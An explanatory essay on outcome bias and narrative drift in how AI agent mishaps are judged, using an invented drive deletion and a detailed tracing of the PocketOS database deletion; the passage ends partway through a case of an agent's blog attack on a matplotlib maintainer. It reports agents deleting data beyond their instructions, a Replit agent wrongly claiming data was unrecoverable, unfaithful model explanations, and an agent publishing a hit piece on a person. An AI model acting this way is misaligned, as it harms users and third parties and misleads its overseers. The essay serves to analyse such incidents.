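# Outcome bias and narrative drift in how AI agent mishaps are judged

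## What is judged when an AI agent fails

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages, with little supervision of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent with access to a company's files can move or delete them itself, so its errors can do damage before anyone can step in. A mishap is anything an agent does that its user or a third party did not want, whether or not harm followed. An incident is a mishap recorded in a report, a study or a database. People who hear of an incident usually ask how dangerous it was, and their answers depend partly on how it happened to end and partly on which version of the story reached them.

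By late 2026 organisations run agents widely, and often deploy them in a hurry. In a survey by the vendor Monte Carlo, cited by the accountancy body ICAEW, 64% of enterprise leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. Many reports of failures first appear on social media. After a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026, the founder gave his account in a post on X. News outlets then quoted him, including Live Science in *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

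### One deletion, two endings

In an invented case, a small architecture practice asks an agent to free up space on its shared drive. The agent lists the folders by size and finds a large one called "old_exports", which nobody has modified for fourteen months. It does not open the folder, look for documents that refer to it, or check whether a copy exists elsewhere. It deletes the folder with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, then reports that the drive now has plenty of room. The folder held the practice's measured surveys of eleven buildings still under contract.

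In one version, the storage provider takes a snapshot of the drive every night. An employee notices after lunch that the folder is missing, restores it in twenty minutes and mentions it to a colleague. In the other version, the snapshots stopped after the practice's payment card expired in the spring. The surveys are lost, so somebody has to measure eleven buildings again, and the owner writes an angry thread that two million people read.

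The agent's transcript, meaning the record of its instructions, messages and actions during the session, is identical in both tellings. Many readers will still feel that the agent in the angry thread was more reckless. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the decider had the same information. Psychologists have produced the effect in experiments where people judged other people's decisions.

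Hindsight bias is a separate error in which people who know an outcome believe it was more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. For example, someone who reads the thread might think the backup was obviously going to fail. A reader shows outcome bias instead if they put the chance of a failed backup at one in fifty whichever ending they read, but still mark the agent down when the files are gone.

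The two decisions are equal only because the agent never checked for a snapshot. If it had confirmed the previous night's snapshot before deleting anything, its decision would have been better, and the harmless outcome would have been partly due to that decision.

### Five questions in one

"How dangerous was it?" runs together at least five questions:

1. What did the agent do, and what did it know at the time?
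2. What harm followed?
3. What harm could have followed?
4. How often do agents do this?
5. What does the event imply for a threat model, that is, for an explicit account of how an AI system could cause serious harm?

"Knew" here refers to the information the agent had in front of it: its instructions, the files it had read, and the results its tools had returned. This can differ from what the user had told it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a researcher at Meta who asked an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Losing an instruction and overriding one are different faults, but the user sees the same deleted messages either way. Telling them apart requires the transcript, which outsiders seldom have. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal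 and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that current AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting.

The harm that followed is often the easiest of the five to establish, but its size is sometimes unclear. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database while its instructions forbade changes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents, treats the case as one of real data loss. In Huang's account, the agent told the user that the data was beyond recovery, but it was in fact recoverable. Both descriptions can be true, depending on whether one measures the harm at the moment of deletion or after the repair.

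Many official schemes also name an event according to whether it caused actual harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions several other schemes have adopted, calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". By these definitions, the deletion of the surveys that were lost is an incident and the deletion of those that were restored is at most a hazard, although the agent ran the same command. The monitor's entry on PocketOS, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), cites direct harm to the company and its customers as the reason for its label.

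Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" rests mainly on realised harm and excludes near misses, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts "near harm". California's SB 53 falls between them. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Requiring harm has a practical advantage, since a regulator can verify a death or a blackout more easily than a possibility. But it also means that the reports omit mishaps identical to the recorded ones except that they happened not to end badly.

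An event's potential severity is the harm it could credibly have caused, as distinct from the harm it did cause. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by chance. Whether the restored folder counts as one depends on why the snapshot existed. If the practice had never thought about backups and the provider happened to switch them on by default, the surveys survived by luck. If the practice tests a restore every month and keeps the snapshots where no agent can reach them, permanent loss was hardly a credible outcome. Potential severity also depends on the kind of action. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that some actions can be reversed if the right controls exist beforehand, whereas nobody can make a recipient unread an email. If the same carelessness had involved a mail account instead of a shared drive, there would have been no snapshot to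 restore.

A single event does not show how often agents do this. Readers of the owner's thread do not know how many other drives agents tidied that week, or in how many of those jobs the agent checked first. Even a large catalogue of failures has the same problem. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from theirs because public disclosures do not include a count of all the times agents ran. Frequency matters more for an agent than for one careless employee because, as the technology writer Om Malik notes, a human mistake is usually local, while an error that a model has learned can recur in every codebase it works on.

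### What a threat model needs

A threat model describes what a serious harm would require and how likely each step is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, presents one in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of significant harm later. The report's example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research.

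*Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes how to roughly estimate the risk of a threat by breaking it into steps. The analyst lists what has to be true for the harm to occur and gives each step a likelihood, based on a capability test, an experiment or an expert's opinion. The analyst then combines the likelihoods and compares the result with the risk that the organisation will tolerate, which is under one percent in the talk's example.

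The architects could do this for the permanent loss of important files. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance that in a given year an agent will try to delete something important without checking, a 50% chance that no permission limit or confirmation prompt stops such an attempt, and a 5% chance that no usable backup exists if the deletion goes through. The yearly risk is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

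The two endings are equally strong evidence about the 10% in the calculation, because the agent did the same thing in both. The difference between them bears on the 5%. The expired payment card is evidence about the practice's backups. With no backups at all, the yearly risk rises twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, though nothing about the agent has changed. A reader who counts the lost surveys against the agent is treating evidence about the backups as evidence about the agent.

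Evidence for a threat model of this kind concerns whether the system can do the harmful thing (capability), whether it tends to (propensity), and what would stop it (safeguards), from permissions and monitoring to backups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses a similar division for scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. Such a scenario requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity.

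A model's capability and propensity vary independently. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user and so is dangerous without being misaligned. A misaligned model is one that behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. A model may also break rules while trying to be helpful but lack the means to do much damage.

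Which evidence carries over from one deployment to another also matters. A framework in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* treats capability and propensity as intrinsic to the AI system, and the deployment context, permissions and affordances (roughly, what its tools and access let it do) as extrinsic. The model's habit of deleting without looking carries over to other deployments, at least under similar instructions and tools, but the expired card was particular to the architects' deployment.

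An event may bear on only one of capability, propensity and threat model. The deletion is no evidence of unusual capability, since a one-line script can delete a folder. It is some evidence of a propensity to act without checking. It is very little evidence for the threat model in Anthropic's report, because carelessly clearing disk space is no sign that an agent would use its access to manipulate an organisation's decisions.

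### Overrating and underrating an event

The angry thread makes it easy for readers to overrate the agent's part in the loss. The loss is real and the story is vivid, but readers who already knew that agents sometimes delete things without checking learn little about agents from one more case, however many surveys the folder held.

The opposite mistake is to overlook an event because nobody was harmed. Kumar and colleagues compare the Replit deletion with a demonstration from June 2025, in which researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on anything malicious. No source documents harm to a customer, so the registry lists the event under demonstrated capability. A ranking by damage would put it well below the database deletion. But the demonstration is more useful for a threat model about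 data theft, because it established that an outsider could carry out a step the whole threat depends on.

Workplace safety bodies met this problem long before AI agents existed. According to RoSPA, the British accident-prevention charity, most businesses still let the severity of the injury decide the scale of an investigation, although that severity is often a matter of chance. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, advises going by the potential consequences and the likelihood of a repeat. It adds that harmless events are easier to investigate because witnesses have less to fear. A worker who releases boiling water may well admit to turning the wrong valve because all the valves look alike if nobody is scalded, but may claim to have no idea how it happened if a colleague is injured.

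*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for agents, likewise counts near misses as a valuable source of learning. Sidhu and colleagues note, however, that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. Still, not every harmless glitch is important. A reader who treats each one as a narrowly avoided catastrophe is again overrating it, this time because of an imagined outcome.

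Sorting an event in any of these ways requires knowing what happened, and most readers have only an account of it. Narrative drift is the change in a story's facts, emphasis or implied cause as people retell it. After the owner's thread has passed through a news site and a few summaries, the story may be that the agent "wiped a company's servers", and it may leave out the expired card, which explains why the loss was permanent.

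## How accounts of danger change as they are retold

Psychologists study changes like these with transmission chains, in which one person passes information to a second, who passes it to a third, and so on. Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method in *Remembering* (1932). As his British participants retold a Native American story, it came to fit their own cultural expectations. More recent studies have used messages about chemicals, nuclear power and medicine. Their results show which parts of a warning tend to survive retelling, though applying them to AI agents takes some inference.

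### A message about triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran fifteen chains of conversations about triclosan, a common but controversial antibacterial agent. The first participant in each chain spent eighteen minutes reading six articles with different views of it. After the articles were taken away, the first participant discussed triclosan with a second for as long as they liked. The second then discussed it with a third, and so on. Chains had seven to twelve members, and the analysis covered only the first ten members. The articles came from the first page of Google's results. Their sources included Wikipedia, Greenpeace and a cosmetics trade association, according to *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study that reused them.

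The researchers coded transcripts of the conversations in two ways. To measure content, they listed 61 units of information, such as heart disease in mice, and followed each one down the chain. They marked a unit as distorted if it changed from one person to the next. To measure what they call the signal, two coders labelled each sentence from the informed speaker as negative (triclosan is dangerous), positive (it is safe or well controlled) or neutral.

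Most of the content disappeared in retelling. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units of information, the second repeated 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. Participants in that chain also introduced seven new units, two of which survived. The messages in different chains grew less alike. At the first position, an average of 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's, and by the tenth position 87% were. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. Two late accounts of the same event can therefore share almost no details even if nobody in either chain lied.

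The signal held up better, especially when it was negative. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of negative statements remained at the tenth position, compared with 11% of positive ones. A message that began with equal numbers of each would be nearly 70% negative by that point.

However, tellers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep or add alarming ones, while those who thought it less dangerous tended to do the reverse. The correlation was modest, at 0.25, and participants rated the danger after passing the message on, so telling an alarming version may have raised some of the ratings. Messages had a clearer effect on listeners. The more a message differed from a listener's earlier view, the more that view moved towards it, with a correlation of 0.55. Since no participant knew anything about triclosan beforehand, the researchers estimated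 the earlier views from a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics.

### How a small bias grows

Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated longer chains. In their model, a person's view of a risk is a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and a message's signal is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. A listener moves part of the way from their old view towards the signal:

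new view = old view + *s* × (signal − old view)

Here *s* is the strength of social influence, estimated at 0.45 in the experiment. If a listener starts at 0.65, the average in the experiment, and hears ten negative and ten positive statements, the signal is 0.5 and the listener's new view is 0.65 + 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.65), or about 0.58.

The listener then changes the message slightly when passing it on. With a probability equal to their new view, they add a negative statement, and otherwise they remove one. They remove a positive statement with that same probability, and otherwise add one. On average, this listener adds about a sixth of a negative statement and removes about a sixth of a positive one, which is hardly noticeable. But the next listener hears a slightly more negative message, is calmed less by it, and so makes it a little more negative still.

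After 50 retellings, most of the simulated messages were either strongly negative or strongly positive. If everyone in the chain started out worried, a neutral message soon came to express their worry. Even a neutral message passed among neutral people could end at either extreme, because an early chance change influenced everyone later in the chain. The simulation assumes that tellers tilt the message towards their own view, and it shows what follows from that assumption. But when the starting views were as varied as the participants', its results after ten retellings did not differ detectably from the experiment's.

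In the model, the direction of drift depends on who retells the story. The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals, which may be why their messages grew more alarming. People who fear AI could likewise turn a story about a deleted folder into one about a rebellious machine, while AI vendors could make it about a careless customer.

Social amplification of risk is the broader term for how people and institutions strengthen or weaken a message about a hazard. *The social amplification of risk framework* describes the idea, which dates from the 1980s, as a conceptual framework rather than a theory. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* gives an example of weakening. Participants in a network could send their neighbours danger or safe signals before a possible disaster. In the first round with a disaster, false safe signals spread further than true warnings,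 but in later rounds the warnings spread further.

A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research body, points out that the word "amplification" may describe a factual miscalculation or only a value judgement. We can't say that people exaggerate a risk unless we know how large it is. Messages about triclosan became more negative as they passed along the chains, but the chemical's dangers were in dispute, so this change cannot show that the last person in a chain was too worried.

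### Dread, and going back to the source

Accounts of some topics may drift more than others. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared nuclear energy with food additives. Nuclear energy is a "dread risk", one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Participants passed written messages along fourteen chains of eight positions, with seven chains for each topic. The first person in each chain read four documents with a balance of positive and negative statements.

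Of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy, 74% were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends, which weakens the evidence for the paper's conclusion that dread speeds up the drift. Stories about AI agents could involve either kind of risk, since clearing a shared drive is mundane, but an AI system that escapes its operators' control has most of the features of a dread risk.

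The study also tested whether reading the original documents would correct the drift. At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message, and in the other they also read the documents. When they read the documents, 20% of statements were distorted, compared with 61% when they did not, but negativity did not fall significantly. With seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone. Still, someone who reads an angry thread about an agent's mishap before reading the transcript may get the facts right but keep the thread's judgement of the agent.

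The University of Warwick's (2018) press release for this study omits that distinction. It quotes the claim that the more people share information, the further it gets from the facts and the "more resilient" it becomes to correction, although in the experiment the facts were the part that responded to correction.

### Press releases and news

Universities often overstate their own research before any journalist does. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases issued by twenty leading British universities in 2011, the original papers, and 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of claim that went further than the paper. For instance, a paper might report that people who drink more wine have higher rates of cancer, and the press release might state that wine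 increases the risk.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A stronger claim about humans from animal or other non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

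These figures are also correlations, and reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings that press officers do. But news stories usually stayed close to the paper when the press release did. Exaggerated press releases did not attract significantly more coverage, so universities seem to have gained little from them.

Overstatement in press releases may have fallen after the study appeared. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found it in 28% of releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, but the samples were small enough that chance could explain the drop. Overstated press releases were still strongly linked to overstated news.

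News coverage of an agent's mishap often relies on the first public account, as it might on a press release. That account may be a post by the person who lost the files, as with PocketOS, or a statement from the company that made the agent. Both the person and the company have an interest in how the story sounds. If five news articles describe the agent as having "ignored" an instruction, they may all have taken the word from one post, in which case they count as one source.

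### When language models do the retelling

AI models now do a growing share of the retelling when they summarise, rewrite or answer questions about the news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, one of the broadcasters, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major factual errors. Developers have since replaced the versions tested, so these rates are out of date. Experiments that compare a text before and after a model rewrites it give better evidence of what kind of change to expect.

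In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through 100-step chains of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a copy of the model received the previous copy's message and an instruction to share the important parts. One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the loss came in the first twenty steps. The city's name always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. Hedges, quotations and percentages mostly vanished within one to three steps. In the original story, a councilman who had voted against the plan argued that the budget was likely to increase. The researchers warn that such a forecast can reach the end of a chain as a plain assertion. Some of the loss occurred because the instruction asked only for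 the important parts, but people who ask for a summary give much the same instruction.

The models also changed the tone, but differently from the people in the triclosan chains. A post about changing jobs fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of emotional intensity. In another test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ended up close to the same moderate level of confidence. Readers rated the final versions as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. If a model had summarised the architects' thread, it might have left out both the anger and the expired payment card, and the calmer version would look better researched than the original without being so.

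Scientists usually hedge their claims, and retelling mostly makes those claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to rewrite. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a sentence's certainty as to lower it. Asking for the style of *The New York Times* made changes in certainty more common. Claude 4.5 Haiku changed the certainty of 48% of scientific findings when it paraphrased them and 75% when it rewrote them as news. Changes could also accumulate over repeated paraphrases. The same model had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Another model scored the sentences for certainty. People often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, but the scoring model matched their average judgement better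 than a typical individual did. Asking the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Models can also turn a single result into a general rule. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for claims broader than the source's. Typically, a result about a stated share of patients becomes a statement about patients in general. For medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more likely, if anything. The models differed widely, and the Claude models did not generalise significantly more than the original abstracts. All ten models are now old, but the error is easy to recognise in stories about agents, as when a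 report of one event, "an agent deleted a folder without opening it", becomes a claim about frequency, "agents delete folders without opening them".

### Posts that nobody rewrites

Much of the copying on social media is exact. A repost or screenshot keeps the original words, and a link can lead back to the source. This removes one cause of drift but leaves others.

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the effect of passing a text along from the effect of shortening it. They had online workers shorten sixteen medical journal abstracts, each about 2,000 characters long, to 64 characters in five steps. Each worker in a chain saw only the previous worker's summary, while workers in a control group wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract. At a given length, the chain summaries stated the study's conclusion correctly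 about 25 percentage points less often than the control summaries. But chains did better than the controls when the intermediate summaries were good, because the workers who wrote those had already picked out the essentials. Summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases were less likely to distort its meaning.

A repost avoids the errors that build up from person to person, and a headline written from the architects' thread is likely to be better than one written from another headline. But any headline has to leave things out, and the link helps only readers who follow it.

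People also choose which posts to pass on and which parts to quote. If the posts that spread are the ones about lost files, readers can get a lopsided picture even when every post is accurate. Emphasis can change opinions even when nothing is retold. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment on AI health advice, messages that stressed the risks of generative AI made readers see it as more dangerous under every condition tested.

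People can also be misled when a correction reaches fewer readers than the original account. Suppose that a week after the thread, the owner finds that a contractor still has copies of nine of the eleven surveys, and posts an update. Two million people read the first post and thirty thousand read the second. Both posts are accurate when written, and nobody misremembers or misquotes either of them, yet nearly everyone who knows the story believes that all eleven surveys are gone. The chain experiments don't show how often this happens on real platforms, because the experimenters decided which message each participant received. The possibility is still a reason to look for later posts by the same person before relying on the first.

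### Details to check first

Four details are especially likely to change in reports about agents. The list is partly a judgement, since the experiments concerned other subjects.

- Who acted. An agent makes a better story than an expired payment card, so a retelling may leave out the people and systems that shared in the failure. It may also credit the agent with a step that a person took, such as giving it permission to delete.
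- The stated motive. "The agent may have taken the folder for old exports" depends on a hedge, which is among the first things a model drops. "The agent ignored the risk" is shorter and more certain, and it turns a guess about a mistake into a claim about the agent's attitude.
- The size of the harm. A striking number often survives without the figures that put it in proportion. "Eleven surveys" may last through many retellings after everyone has forgotten how many other surveys the practice kept elsewhere.
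- Whether anyone undid the harm. Recovery usually comes after the first account, and so depends on a correction reaching the same readers. In the Replit case, even the agent's own first report on recovery was wrong.

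## Tracing a viral report back to the event

To check details like these, a reader has to work backwards from the version that reached them. There are five steps:

1. Find the first account, and note who wrote it and what they stood to gain or lose.
2. Separate what a log or screenshot records from what the teller concludes from it.
3. Read a statement from each party involved, or note that a party has made none.
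4. Look for corrections, including later posts by whoever told the story first.
5. Date every claim.

The PocketOS deletion is a good worked example because the customer and the hosting company both published detailed accounts, and each had reasons to blame the other.

### The founder's post

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists three news reports of the deletion and links to a post on X that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published on 25 April 2026. Five days later the post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). At least two of the three listed reports, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) and a piece in PC Gamer, retell Crane's post, so they are not independent evidence of what happened.

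PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Deleting the volume required an access token, a string of characters that authorises software to give commands to a service. Cursor found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions.

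The volume held the live database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the call took nine seconds. It deleted the backups along with the volume. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

Crane had a lot at stake. His customers were meeting drivers whose bookings they could not see, he had contacted lawyers, and he blamed Railway and Cursor rather than his own company. That is a good reason to check his claims about who was at fault, though little reason to doubt his account of what happened on his screen.

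### What the record shows

Crane published two extracts from the record: the command that deleted the volume, and the agent's reply when he asked it why. The command is a single request to delete one volume. Railway later agreed that it had received and carried out the request, so the deletion is as well supported as any other fact in the story.

Readers depend on Crane's description of what led up to the command. He could see the session, but readers have only two extracts, which do not show what instructions the agent had or how it came to look for a token. His statement that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" also depends on whether it needed a person's approval to run commands. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a programmer's critique of the post, assumes that PocketOS had switched such protections off. That is also an inference, because Crane does not give his settings.

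Crane had also partly inferred the loss of the backups from Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He could no longer find them, but he said Railway had not yet been able to tell him whether it could recover the data. In its first report, based on his post, Tom's Hardware noted that Railway was hedging but still called the destruction of the database "irretrievable".

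### Railway's account

Railway responded on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab wrote that the company had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and the company also kept separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

Crane, who had been urging other customers to reconsider using Railway, confirmed that the data was back. That confirmation matters because a hosting company has an interest in announcing a full recovery, and Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's tools for agents. Railway also made the unflattering admission that its API, the interface through which programs send commands, deleted volumes at once, while its dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them. Abdelwahab reports that API deletions now wait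 48 hours too, which gives users time to undo them but is not the confirmation step Crane had asked for.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Railway replied that it offered narrower tokens, but conceded that its token creation process did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's writer created a token and found that its scope depended on where in the interface the user created it. Even the narrowest kind could delete volumes within one environment. So Crane was wrong that all tokens had the same reach, but apparently right that he could not have limited one to changing domains.

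Leib asked the other two parties, Cursor and Anthropic, for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), a follow-up on the recovery. Railway could confirm what reached its servers, but not what the agent had read or written beforehand.

### Dates and later versions

Crane wrote in the post that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and mentioned 23 April as the day before it, so the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database lists the same date. Leib writes that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, but Tom's Hardware reproduces an announcement dated 27 April. A difference in time zones would explain the discrepancy.

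Checking dates also helps establish what a number measures. Crane wrote on the Saturday that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. Later versions called this a "30-hour outage", but PocketOS was already running again on the three-month-old backup when Crane wrote, and the missing data did not return until the Sunday. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes, but he was counting from when he connected with Crane, not from the deletion.

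The table compares Crane's post with some of these versions. Three of them are included only as examples of drift: Mallett's (2026) *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Smith's (2026) *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, and The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*.

| Detail | Crane's first account | A later version | Best reading of the evidence |
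|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs Cursor | Cursor, using Anthropic's model | Mallett, 29 April: Cursor is "operated by Anthropic" | Anysphere makes Cursor, and Anthropic makes the model |
| Day of the deletion | Friday 24 April | Leib, 30 April: the day before Sunday | Friday 24 April |
| Credential | A Railway token | Smith, 11 September: an AWS key | A Railway token |
| Backups | Disappeared in the same call as the volume | Smith: the agent went looking for them and deleted them too | One call hid them, and Railway recovered the data |
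| Recovery | Not yet known | OECD, 27 April: "significant data loss", with no recovery mentioned | Railway restored the data on 26 April |
| Remaining gap | Three months of data | The Deep Dive: the gap remains after the restoration | Railway reports recovering everything |

Some of these errors matter more than others. Getting the day wrong doesn't change how dangerous the incident was. Naming the wrong credential shifts part of the blame from Railway to Amazon, which runs AWS. Smith's account of the backups is a more serious error because it turns a side effect of one command into a second, deliberate act. An agent that sought out backups after deleting a database would be evidence of a much more alarming propensity.

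Smith's article is an interview with the head of AppViewX, which sells software for monitoring credentials, including AWS keys. The article explains how this software would have flagged the AWS key at PocketOS. The error suits the sales pitch, but the article does not show whether Smith or the interviewee made it.

A source that contains errors can still be useful. Leib gets the day wrong and describes Cursor as Railway's product, but also obtained statements from Crane and Railway's chief executive about the recovery. The OECD monitor's AI-generated summary is dated only a day after the restoration, which may explain why it doesn't mention that the data was restored.

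Corrections do not always appear where readers of the first version will see them. The Daily WTF added the recovery to the end of its original article, while Tom's Hardware published a separate follow-up. The AI Incident Database mentions the recovery in its description, but the follow-up is not among its three reports. Someone who opened only the linked Tom's Hardware report would still read that the data was gone for good.

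### The agent's "confession"

Crane called the agent's reply a confession. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Such replies make good headlines, and Live Science and PC Gamer both used this one in theirs. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) led with an apology from another agent, which had deleted 48,000 files.

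Readers could check parts of the reply against a full transcript, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or whether anyone had asked it to delete anything. But "I guessed" is a claim about why the agent acted, which the transcript may not show unless the agent wrote down its assumption before sending the command.

The reply also applies one of the rules it quotes more broadly than its wording allows. The rule forbids destructive "git commands" (git is a tool that tracks versions of code), but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, without using git. Mallett then described the rule as a safeguard against destructive actions in general. The deletion may well have broken another instruction, but readers can't tell without seeing the instructions.

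When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model writes a new answer based largely on the text in its context. Here that text included the safety rules, the agent's own actions and a question from the person whose database it had deleted. The agent would probably have apologized and listed the broken rules whatever had led to the deletion. The Daily WTF's writer points out that the agent could name the rules because they were in its context. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* says that models tend to be obsequious, and doubts that one could assign blame accurately after a major mistake.

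Research on simpler tasks supports these doubts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was plausible but did not match what had happened inside the model.

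Even the reasoning a model writes before it answers can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

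The Daily WTF's writer goes further and claims that a language model cannot explain its reasoning at all, which is probably too strong. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, so it had some access to its own states, but not reliably.

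In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and could give a reason for choosing it.

These models are older than the one at PocketOS, and none of the experiments involved deleting a database, so the percentages do not apply to that incident. The experiments do show that a fluent explanation can be false. A confession is therefore best used as a list of claims to check against the logs.

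### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the attack as the agent's own doing. His account was public by 12 February, when Willison (2026) linked to it.

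Much of the record was public, including the code change, the comments and the attack. Shambaugh used activity data from GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to find that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was operating the account, but it does not show whether anyone had told the software what to write.

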